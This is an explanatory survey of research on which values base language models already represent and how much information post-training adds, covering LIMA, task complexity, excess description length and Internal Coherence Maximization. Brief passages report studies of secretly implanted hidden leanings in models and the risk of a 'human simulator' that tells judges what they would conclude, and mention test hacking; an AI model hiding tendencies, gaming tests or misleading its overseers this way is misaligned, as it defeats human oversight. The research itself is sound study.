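# Which human values pretrained language models already represent, and which they must be taught

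## Background: base models, labels, and what it means for a value to be already there

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the preceding text. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, they fit the network to an enormous body of text. In post-training, they adapt it to answer questions and follow instructions, and they usually try to give it values, such as being honest or refusing to help with a crime. But the pretraining text is full of people praising, forbidding, apologising and complaining, so a model may already have learned much of what developers try to teach it in post-training. How much it has learned varies from one value to another and depends on what one means by a model "having" a value.

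### How developers make a language model

*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) compares pretraining to autocomplete. The network takes in a text one word at a time and gives a probability to every word that might follow. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, so that the word that did follow gets a higher probability in similar contexts. A base model is a network that has had only this training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose makers published every stage of the work. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the larger version, pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

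Nobody labels pretraining text for right and wrong, but predicting it well still takes some grasp of what people want and how they treat each other. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the continuation written by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, David has wanted the same job for months, has to choose between helping a friend and protecting his own ambitions, and writes her a lukewarm reference. Writing such a continuation takes some model of what both characters want and what one friend owes another.

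A base model treats any text it is given, including a question, as text to continue. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the base model Llama 3.1 405B, which supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

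The classic recipe for post-training begins with fine-tuning, in which developers train the base model further on a smaller, chosen set of demonstrations, which are prompts with good answers. Then they collect preference labels by having a person read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. They use these labels to train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of response people preferred. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes methods that skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons. Post-training can take a lot of human judgement. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025)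 puts the human input to Meta's Llama 2 chat models at nearly 30,000 demonstrations and 3 million preference labels.

An easier way to steer a model, without changing its weights, is to put a few labelled cases, called in-context examples, into the prompt. For instance, a user can give it three messages labelled "polite" or "rude", followed by a fourth with no label. The model's most probable continuation is then a label for the fourth message. The effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt.

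### Three kinds of value

"Lying is wrong" is a moral value. People state it, argue over its exceptions and build plots on it in nearly every body of writing. Cultural values determine which behaviour is acceptable in a given society. A guest who leaves food on the plate may insult the host in one country and compliment the host's generosity in another, so nobody can judge whether the guest was rude without knowing the country. An idiosyncratic preference belongs to one person, and nobody could infer it from a general description of the task or of the person's group. Wen and colleagues invented the example of a reader who likes poems better if they mention the sun.

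The boundaries between moral rules, cultural norms and personal tastes are loose. A family's rule about phones at dinner falls somewhere between a cultural norm and a personal taste, and many moral rules hold in only one society.

### Represented, salient, or a default leaning

The claim that a base model "has" a value could mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

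Saying that a value is already there may mean that the model **represents** it, so that researchers can read the value's distinctions from the numbers the network computes on its way to a prediction. They usually do this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those numbers. In a hypothetical example, a religious community forbids lighting a fire on the Sabbath. A researcher gives a base model descriptions of acts and labels some of them, and the probe learns to separate what the community would condemn from what it would allow. The model can also predict the condemnation in text, plausibly completing "The elders were shocked to hear that he had..." But it doesn't condemn these acts itself when the prompt leaves out the community. Asked only which of two acts is worse, it judges by harm and disregards the Sabbath rule, and in stories with no religious setting, its characters light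 stoves on Saturdays without comment from the narrator.

A **salient** value is one that the model picks out from a short task description, with no labels. For example, harmlessness is salient in a base model if the model sorts pairs of replies well when given only the statement "reply A is more harmless than reply B". But harmlessness is not a default leaning of that model, because if it is given a page of forum insults to continue, the most likely next line is another insult. A case of salience without representation is harder to construct, because a network that sorts replies by harmlessness must compute something that tells them apart. An experiment may still seem to show such a case, because a linear probe can miss the representation, for example by looking at the wrong layer.

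A value's salience also depends on the description in the prompt. The Sabbath rule stops being obscure once the prompt names the community, but the sun-lover's taste stays obscure when the description is only "which poem is better". Wen and colleagues tested this second case with pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and they counted that one as the better. They then ran an automatic search for the labels that were most coherent according to a 70-billion-parameter Llama base model. The resulting labels were no better than random guessing. A model of that size can almost certainly tell whether a poem mentions the sun, but nothing in the description indicated that this was the criterion.

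A model's **default leaning** is what it favours when nobody has told it whose values to apply. It can have this leaning without representing the value involved. Suppose a small model is trained only on novels from one country, in which every dinner guest finishes the plate. The guests it writes about will finish theirs too. But its training text contains no guest who leaves food, rude or polite, so a probe for table manners would find nothing, and the model would sort guests by courtesy no better than chance. According to Bowman, the text that real base models produce resembles their training text in the values it expresses, both explicitly and through implicit biases, and developers can change this considerably afterwards.

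Marks and colleagues propose an account of how representation and leaning fit together in a finished model. On their account, pretraining produces a model that can simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, as the default. The model can still portray villains in stories. Part of their evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how Assistant-like a character is. They found the same direction in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They also note that researchers may find representations reused from pretraining more easily than new ones, which would bias the evidence in favour of their account.

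The difference between representing a value and favouring it matters to an older argument about AI risk. In a note later added to his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky says that its point about the complexity of human values bears on what it takes to get a superintelligence to want the right things. He was rejecting the view of some readers that the essay had predicted very capable machines would struggle to understand what people value, and that language models had refuted it. A successful probe shows only that a model represents a value, so it doesn't settle the argument for either side.

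### Eliciting, pointing and teaching

If a model lacks a value in one of these senses, developers have to add something, whether a little or a lot. **Eliciting** means bringing out a value the model already represents, with little or no added information. **Pointing** means adding only the information about which represented value developers want. **Teaching** means adding distinctions the model does not yet represent.

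Performance alone is not enough to distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, observe that both can give the same score before training, and that fine-tuning can raise the score in both cases. They propose instead to measure how much information training puts into the model.

Labels can show a model which value to apply without teaching it that value. Suppose a reader likes poems that mention the sun, and the model already represents sixteen features by which readers might rank poems, including rhyme, length, sadness, the sea and the sun. With no labels, the model fails because it can't tell which feature this reader cares about. The reader then labels a pair on which eight of the sixteen tastes would choose the first poem and eight the second, which rules out eight tastes. Three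 more pairs that each halve the remaining tastes leave only one, and the model can then rank any poem for this reader. The model could tell sun poems from the rest all along, and the sentence "this reader likes poems that mention the sun" would have identified the taste without any labels. An observer who saw only failure at zero labels and success at four might mistakenly report that the taste "must be taught".

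Fewer than four labels may be enough. If only the sun taste prefers the first poem in the first pair, a label favouring that poem identifies the taste immediately. Donoway and colleagues show that when only one of *m* equally likely rules fits a labelled example, that example removes log *m* bits of uncertainty about the rule, which is four bits for sixteen rules. A yes-or-no label gives at most one bit on average, so getting four bits from one label depends on seeing an unlikely label. Real networks, unlike the one in this toy example, do not hold a list of sixteen equally likely tastes, and the number of labels they need has to be found by experiment.

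A reader might prefer whichever poem reminds her most of her grandfather, whom nobody has ever written about. Her labels might show that she likes poems that mention pipe smoke. But if a street name reminds her of him in the next poem, and a card game in the one after, her earlier labels won't help the model predict either preference, so she has to teach the model about him.

Research on in-context examples has drawn the same distinction. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reported that models often perform a task without relying on the pairing of inputs and labels in the prompt, as if the examples served mainly to locate a task the model could already do. It warned that the method may fail on a task whose pairing the model has not already captured. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, then separated recognizing a task from learning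 a new mapping, using three families of models from that time and 16 classification datasets, including sentiment and toxicity. In one condition they assigned the labels at random, so that the examples could show only what kind of task it was. With eight such examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by around 10 points, and neither larger models nor more examples improved much on that. In another condition they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers or letters and removed hints from the prompt, so that the model had to work out the mapping from the pairs. Small models did badly, while large ones kept improving with more examples.

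The second condition, like the first, may point the model to concepts it already has rather than teach it new ones. The model may well have represented "positive" and "negative" already and needed only to learn that 0 stood for one of them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models may be mapping the patterns back to concepts from pretraining, which would make the apparent learning an advanced form of recognition. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) breaks a task's defining concept into components, measures which of them a model recovers, and checks whether the examples single out one concept. If the examples do not, a wrong guess is weak evidence of what the model represents.

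The choice of training method does not reveal which of the three is going on either. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, make this argument about capabilities, and much of it carries over. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for straying from the base model. Under the best solution to that problem, two responses *a* and *b* to the same prompt have the odds

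log [q(a) / q(b)] = log [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)] / β

where p₀ is the base model's probability, q the probability after training, and R the reward. Say a base model is a thousand times likelier to flatter a bad essay than to criticise it candidly. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so candour becomes the likelier response once its advantage in reward exceeds 6.9β. The change in behaviour would look dramatic, and all of it would be reweighting of something the base model could already write. Li and Liu reserve "creation" for training that brings practically unreachable behaviour within reach. Their test concerns what a model can produce, which is a little different from what it represents, and they admit that they have no unique way to measure the boundary.

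Researchers disagree about how much of post-training is elicitation. Lambert long found it useful to think of post-training this way, but now thinks the view is likely to hold only for lighter recipes, because developers spend a growing share of computing power on reinforcement learning. The examples behind this doubt come mostly from mathematics and reasoning, so they do not show that values need as much reinforcement learning. The boundary between eliciting and teaching is probably also a matter of degree. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on medical terms and their code numbers, found that the strongest predictor of how quickly a model learned a fact was whether the base model already had partial knowledge of it. Values may not behave like code numbers, but a base model could conceivably also represent a value only in part.

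### What depends on the answer

The clearest consequence of a model already representing a value is that post-training needs fewer labels. If post-training has to teach helpfulness from scratch, millions of comparisons may be justified. If it only has to pick out the concept of helpfulness the model already has, most of those comparisons are redundant, and the effort could go to values that do need teaching, such as the customs of people who have left little text.

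Training a model without labels still depends on somebody's judgement about values. In the usual method, which uses labels, the values are implicit in many small decisions by annotators. Bowman describes an alternative, constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of norms and train the model to follow it. Outside bodies could then have a say in the list. But the model still has to interpret the norms. Given only "show respect to elders", it will apply some society's idea of respect, quite possibly the one that dominates its training text, even though nobody chose it. Wen and colleagues want to do away with most human labels, but they still want people to check that the model interprets a constitution as its writers intended.

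Labels are also limited by the competence of the people who give them. Wen and colleagues asked annotators to decide which of two blog posts a man wrote, and the annotators were right about 60% of the time. A base model trained on labels it generated itself reached about 80%, as good as training on the correct answers, while prompting it with the human labels did much worse. Something similar can happen with values. An annotator who cannot follow a long technical answer can judge only whether it seems honest, not whether it is. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this danger in terms that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2021. Training might produce a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, or a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. The two give the same answer wherever the judge is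 right, so the judge's labels in those cases cannot distinguish them. Unlike the blog task, a contested moral question has no recorded answer to check against, so a developer needs some other reason to trust the model's judgement over the annotators'.

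## How much information it takes to bring out a value or to teach one

Nobody can list the tastes a real base model represents the way they were listed in the poem example, so researchers have measured how much post-training adds to what a model learned in pretraining in other ways. At first they counted training examples. More recently they have counted bits, which lets them compare a prompt, a set of labels and a change to the weights on the same scale.

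### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (their word for post-training) only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough for post-training. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers, most of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, without preference labels or reinforcement learning. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers rated the resulting model's answers at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65% of comparisons, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43%.

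Most of the experiment concerned helpful answers in a consistent style, but a small part involved a value. Thirteen of the training prompts were somewhat toxic or malicious, and the team wrote answers that fully or partly refused them and explained why. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. Thirteen refusals can hardly teach a model what a harmful request is, so the base model probably represented much of that already. It is unclear how much the thirteen examples contributed, because the team reported no safety comparison with a model trained without them.

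Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that comparing chat answers does not show whether a model has learned a task. They fine-tuned one copy of a Llama 3 base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On a mathematics test, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But when they asked GPT-4o which copy had given the better answer, it chose the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time. When they varied the amount of training data, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. In mathematics, coding and other tasks, accuracy grew as a power of the number of examples.

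A model might likewise learn some parts of a value from fewer examples than others. After a hundred examples, it may sound respectful towards the elderly but still be improving at judging what a particular family would find disrespectful. A test that rewards the respectful tone would not detect that improvement.

Some of the disagreement was about definitions, because the hypothesis did not specify what counts as knowledge or a capability, or how well a model must perform before we can say it could do the task all along.

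### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced those words with the length of a computer program. For them a task T consists of the possible inputs and outputs, a probability for each input, and a rule for scoring answers. The task's complexity at performance δ is the length in bits of the shortest program P whose average score is at least δ:

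C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

This program has to contain everything it uses. The conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest program that may also use a model with weights θ. The difference between them is the information that the model contains about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Suppose the inputs are pairs of replies, and a program scores a point whenever it picks the one that people in a certain village would find more courteous. Without a language model, a program that is right 90% of the time would have to encode both the language and the village's manners, which would make it enormous. With a model trained on text about the village, a few lines of code and the village's name might be enough, because nearly all the information is in the model and the developer only has to specify whose judgment to use. If nobody has ever written about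 the village, the program must also describe its customs, and the conditional complexity rises by the length of that description in bits.

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many complex tasks have short programs once the program can use a pretrained model. It no longer conflicts with the finding that performance keeps improving, because reaching 70% may take few bits and reaching 95% a great many. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole trade-off between program length and performance rather than setting a maximum length for a program to count as superficial.

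No algorithm can find the shortest program for every task, so the team wrote several kinds of program and used the length of the shortest one at each level of performance as an upper limit on the minimum length. Some programs put worked examples in the prompt. Others contained compressed training data and fine-tuned the model before answering. The longest programs contained changes to the model's weights. A program's length included its script, data and any new weights, but not standard software libraries.

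Some of the programs were very short. The base models got between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school mathematics problems right without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that. In translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard score for translations.

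Reaching a base model's best performance could take far more information. The small model SmolLM3 kept improving at mathematics until the programs reached about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of all 3 billion of its weights, so such a program amounts to a new model. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, whereas the post-trained version improved little beyond 10,000 bits. These results suggest that post-training makes strong performance much easier to reach, even where pretraining had already made it possible. But both models' post-training data included training data for the mathematics and instruction-following tests, which may explain part of the drop in information needed.

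The team did not measure I(T_δ; θ) itself, because that would require finding the shortest program that works without any model. The method is also too coarse for the smallest cases. A script that only puts a prompt into the model takes 3,704 bits, so if a single preference took ten bits to identify, the method could not distinguish those bits from the overhead.

### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues measure how much information a model absorbs from its labels. They explain the method with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers, and she sends them to Bob one at a time, in as few bits as she can.

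1. Before each answer, the model gives a probability to every possible answer. An answer with probability p costs −log₂ p bits to send, which is one bit at a probability of 1/2 and about a tenth of a bit at 93%.
2. Alice and Bob each train their copy on that answer, in exactly the same way, and go on to the next question with the improved model.
3. After n answers, they add up the costs. The total is the description length of the labels.
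4. They measure the average cost of an answer to new questions under the final model, multiply it by n, and subtract the result from the total.

The remainder is the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = (total cost of the n labels while the model learns) − n × (average cost of a new label under the final model)

The subtraction removes the uncertainty that remains after training. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the same kind of quantity as the area between a curve showing the bits needed to encode each label, which falls during training, and the level at which that curve ends. Earlier researchers had used description lengths to judge how easily probes can read information from a network.

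EDL can distinguish eliciting from teaching when test scores can't, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two models start by guessing on yes-or-no questions about courtesy, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and both end training at 0.1 bits per label. The fast learner's loss is 1 bit on the first label, 0.3 on the second and 0.1 on each of the next eight, for a total of 2.1 bits. Its final version would have a total loss of 1 bit on the same ten labels, so its EDL is 1.1 bits. The slow learner improves steadily over 1,000 labels, with an average loss of 0.55 bits and a total of 550. Its final version would have a total loss of 100 bits, so its EDL is 450 bits. The two models score the same before and after training, but the slow learner has absorbed about 400 times as much information.

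The curves also have different shapes. When training elicits an ability, EDL per example falls steadily as the training set grows, because later examples mostly repeat information from earlier ones. When training teaches an ability, EDL per example may rise first. Donoway and colleagues explain the rise with the coupon collector problem, in which a collector receives random coupons and wants a full set. If a village has ten unfamiliar customs and each label concerns one of them at random, it takes about 29 labels on average to cover them all. Until then, the model keeps failing wherever a missing custom matters, and labels become more useful as more of the customs are covered. The shape can be misleading if the model is also learning how to format its answers, so they recommend counting only the bits in the answer itself.

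A low EDL suggests that training elicited an ability the model already had only if the model also improved a lot. If an annotator answers by flipping a coin, each label takes one bit to encode at both the start and the end of training, so the EDL is zero without any improvement. The labels of the reader who judges poems by her grandfather could give nearly the same result.

The measure is also harder to apply to values, because it weights each rule by how often the rule applies. A rule that saves one bit on one question in a hundred adds about a hundredth of a bit per question. A norm about how to speak to the dying might therefore hardly show up in the measure, even if it matters enormously to the people concerned. Donoway and colleagues also developed the framework only for fine-tuning on correct answers, and say it needs more work before it covers reinforcement learning or preference optimization,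 the usual ways of training on preference labels.

### What the experiments found

*Bits That Count*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested the idea on several families of models. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had an ability, a few bits in a single example often brought out much of its maximum performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

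Donoway and colleagues describe an experiment that answers much of the objection that "elicited" and "taught" are just names for easy and hard tasks. Experimenters first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, written with the usual operator, and then measured how much information it needed for a related task. Although the task had not changed, it now behaved like a case of eliciting, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

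Another approach limits how much of the network can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) describes experiments that trained only a small random selection of a model's weights. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and one with all its weights fine-tuned. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands or tens of thousands of weights. At 16 bits each, a hundred weights can store at most 1,600 bits. A new skill seems unlikely to fit into that, so the training must mostly have given access to something the network could already do.

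### From a prior probability to a number of labels

The minimum number of labels needed to identify a single preference depends on its prior probability, meaning the probability a model assigns it before seeing any labels. Suppose, for illustration, that a model assigns two preferences equal probability of being the one a developer wants. Each has a prior probability of 1/2, so identifying the right one takes −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. If the model instead assigns equal probability to 1,024 preferences, each starts at 1/1,024 and identifying the right one takes 10 bits. A yes-or-no label provides at most one bit on average, so the developer needs at least 10 labels, all of them correct.

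Errors raise the number. Say that one label in ten is wrong. The right preference then agrees with a label 90% of the time, while a typical rival agrees half the time by luck. A correct label multiplies the odds in favour of the right preference by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a wrong one multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The average gain per label, in bits, is

0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.53

so 10 bits take about 19 labels.

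Even 19 labels may be too few if some are wrong. If two are wrong, the right preference fits the other 17. Each of the 1,023 alternatives has about one chance in 2,700 of fitting at least 17 by luck, so there is roughly a 30% chance that at least one of them fits as well as the right preference. With 30 labels, three of them wrong, that chance is below 1%.

The number of labels needed grows slowly as the preference becomes less expected. A preference with a prior probability of one in a million needs about 20 clean labels, or 38 at the same error rate. But if the model does not represent the preference, no number of labels can identify it, because it is not among the candidates. So if a model needs thousands of labels for one simple preference, it is either learning new distinctions or using the labels very inefficiently.

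Real models are not perfect reasoners about probability, but a formula of this kind describes them fairly well. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived one for examples placed in the prompt. With one wanted task and one rival, it implies that after n examples

odds of the wanted task = (ρ₊ / ρ₋) × (P₊ / P₋)^(Kn)

where ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the two tasks' prior probabilities, P₊ and P₋ the probabilities they give to an example, and K a measure of how efficiently the model uses examples. Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial text from five sources in equal shares, and the priors they recovered with the formula were roughly equal, as they should be. From the first 5% of a learning curve, the formula also predicted the rest better than three alternatives did.

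A little fine-tuning on text from just one source strongly changed the small models' priors but left their knowledge of each source unchanged. That corresponds to raising a preference's prior from 1/1,024 towards 1/2, which brings out a value the model already represents instead of teaching it a new one.

### The missing measurements for values

No one appears to have published a measurement of the task complexity or the EDL of a value. Researchers have mostly tried these measures on mathematics, translation and instruction following, where they can check answers against a key. The definitions would also cover courtesy or fairness, but someone would first have to supply a scoring rule, which for a contested value means choosing whose judgements count as correct.

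The closest experiment on values adapts the idea of limiting how many weights can change. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, wanted to find tendencies that a model shows only in rare situations. They took versions of Qwen3-14B that other researchers had secretly given a leaning, such as concern for animal welfare or opposition to AI regulation. They fine-tuned the animal-welfare version and the ordinary Qwen3-14B on 200 examples of an assistant steering people towards vegan food, letting training change only a fraction of a small set of added weights. The version with the leaning picked up the behaviour more readily, and the difference was clearest when training could change 10 to 20% of the added weights. Across their experiments, models generally learned nothing when too few weights could change, and the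 difference disappeared when too many could.

This experiment measures a leaning, not whether a model represents a value. Kane and colleagues chose behaviours that models can already produce, and the models differ only in how often they produce them. All the models had been through post-training, and the leanings in this experiment came from deliberate fine-tuning, not from pretraining text. Kane and colleagues give no error rates for the method. Still, a similar experiment on base models could compare how much training different values need.

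Other researchers have compressed preferences into words. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for finding a short list of principles behind a set of comparisons between responses. A language model proposes principles, and the method groups similar ones and keeps those that best help a language model reproduce the original choices. Such a list, together with the model that applies it, is close to what Vergara-Browne and colleagues mean by a short program. Nobody has measured the list's length in bits, but a few sentences might compress to a few hundred bits.

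However, the list of principles alone doesn't determine the choices. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) applied the same principles in two ways. In one, a language model weighed all the principles together, and in the other, each principle had a vote. The two methods agreed on only 73% of the comparisons, while coin flips would agree on half. A full description of someone's preferences must therefore also include how to weigh the principles against each other, which takes more bits.

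In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) started with 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its models. They gave four base models some neutral training in following instructions, then trained a separate copy on each value, using 4,000 preference pairs per value. Public datasets had enough pairs for only 49 of the values. The training consistently moved the models towards the value they were trained on. But because every value got the same number of pairs, the results don't show whether some values needed fewer than others.

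## Finding a value without any human labels

A salient value should need only a short description and no labels. The simplest test is to ask the model directly, but base models tend to do badly at this. When Wen and colleagues asked a Llama base model which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, its answers were no better than chance. They therefore developed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for the set of labels that the model can best predict from one another. ICM matched human labels on several tasks but failed completely on the sun poems. Critics of this kind of search argue that it finds the most prominent feature, which may not be the intended one.

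### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

ICM starts with unlabelled statements, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and labels each one true or false. The model gets no description of the value beyond the wording of these statements. ICM gives each possible set of labels, D, a score with two parts.

The first part, mutual predictability, measures how well the model can guess each label from the rest. The program puts all the other labelled examples into the prompt, reads off the probability the model gives to the remaining label, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

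P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

Here xᵢ is a statement and yᵢ is its label. The sum is zero if the model is certain of every label, and negative otherwise. Labels that all follow one familiar concept get a high score, because the model can work out the concept from the other examples.

Unfortunately, marking every statement "true" is also very predictable. The second part of the score therefore counts contradictions, I(D). "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true, and neither can two different answers to the same sum. The full score is

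U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of predictability against consistency. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50.

They illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating the automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

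The probabilities in this table are invented, to show how the score works with α = 50.

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | 50 × P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 0 | −10.3 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| false, true, true, false | 0.50 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.96 | −8.2 | 4 | −12.2 |

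The first set of labels scores highest. Marking everything true is slightly more predictable, but it scores lower only because it contains two contradictory pairs, each of which the formula counts twice, once in each order. The third set labels both honesty and test hacking harmless, and no familiar concept fits both.

The second set is as orderly as the first, because it sorts the statements perfectly by harmfulness. It scores worse only because the statements contain the word "harmless", whose meaning the model has learned. Without such a word, the search would have no basis for choosing a value over its opposite. In a comment on the forum post by Wen and colleagues, a researcher who was replicating the method also thought that these "semantic anchors", together with logical consistency, contributed much of its success.

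Four statements have only 16 possible sets of labels, but two thousand have far too many to check. ICM looks for a good set with simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a change for the worse so that it doesn't get stuck early:

1. It picks eight examples, labels them at random and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, usually one with a logical link to those already labelled. It may also return to an old example, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
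3. It gives this example whichever label the base model finds more probable, with the other labelled examples in the prompt.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries every consistent combination for the two and keeps the one with the best score.
5. It keeps the change if the score has risen. If the score has changed by a negative amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

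At the start, the search has an 82% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 2. After a thousand steps, T is about 1.3 and the chance is only 21%. Each new label adds a negative term to P(D), so a label that doesn't remove a contradiction can raise the score only by making other labels easier to predict. The search took two to four steps per example on average.

### Results with no labels

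Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several answers to mark as true or false. Alpaca contains pairs of replies to a user, from which the model must choose the more helpful and harmless one. The other two tasks were checking solutions to school mathematics problems and picking out the blog post written by a man. People were right only about 60% of the time on the blog posts. For every task except the blog posts, the team ran ICM on between 2,000 and 2,600 examples, used the resulting labels to prompt or fine-tune the base model, and measured its accuracy on new examples. They used Llama 3.1 8B for mathematics and the 70B version for TruthfulQA and Alpaca.

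| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| More helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Correct mathematics | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

The reference labels are the correct answers, except on Alpaca, where each one is a single person's judgement.

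Only Alpaca tests a value, and the results are modest. A model trained on ICM's labels disagreed with the majority of four people on almost a third of the pairs, though some of that disagreement is probably due to noise in the majority's verdicts. ICM may have beaten the human training labels because each of those came from one annotator, with that person's mistakes and quirks, while the model's labels followed a more widely shared idea of a good reply. A control experiment fits this explanation, since labels with the same accuracy as ICM's but with randomly scattered errors worked considerably worse.

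The researchers then trained an assistant from the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. Their examples were 5,000 pairs of outputs, each with the statement "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". Hundreds of long conversations do not fit into one prompt, so they changed the search. They divided the examples into groups, fine-tuned the model on the labels of all groups but one, and used it to relabel the remaining group. They trained a reward model on the resulting labels and used it to guide reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a second assistant in the same way, but with a reward model trained on high-quality human labels.

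One of Anthropic's production reward models, based on Claude 4 Opus, rated the two assistants about equal on average. The assistant trained without human preference labels scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and coding. These scores measure how well the assistants met Anthropic's existing standards, not whether those standards were right.

A Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 ICM labels beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6%, but on average it did worse than one trained on 5,000 human labels. Much of the gap between these two came from two difficult test sets, one on chat and one on mathematics, where most of the reward models scored close to chance. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the assistant trained without human labels beat its human-supervised counterpart.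 The newer, more mixed result fits the idea that ordinary helpfulness and harmlessness are salient to the model while some finer judgements are not.

### Simpler methods work almost as well

The search may matter less than the results suggest. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried to get the same improvement with simpler methods. On Alpaca, putting a single example with a random label in the prompt raised accuracy to within one percentage point of what several correctly labelled examples achieved. Like the random labels that Pan and colleagues used, this example could only have clarified the task and its format.

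Random labels helped less on mathematics, where accuracy reached only about 61%, against 68% with correct labels. Bootstrapping worked better. In this method, the model labels a few examples, those labels go into the prompt for the next batch, and the process repeats. Bootstrapping combined with a check for contradictions closed 83 to 100% of the gap between asking the model directly and giving it many correct examples. This combined method never computes mutual predictability but may raise it indirectly.

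So the evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness are salient doesn't depend on ICM's search. This matters because Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce the search with the published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had covered 256 examples. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were right.

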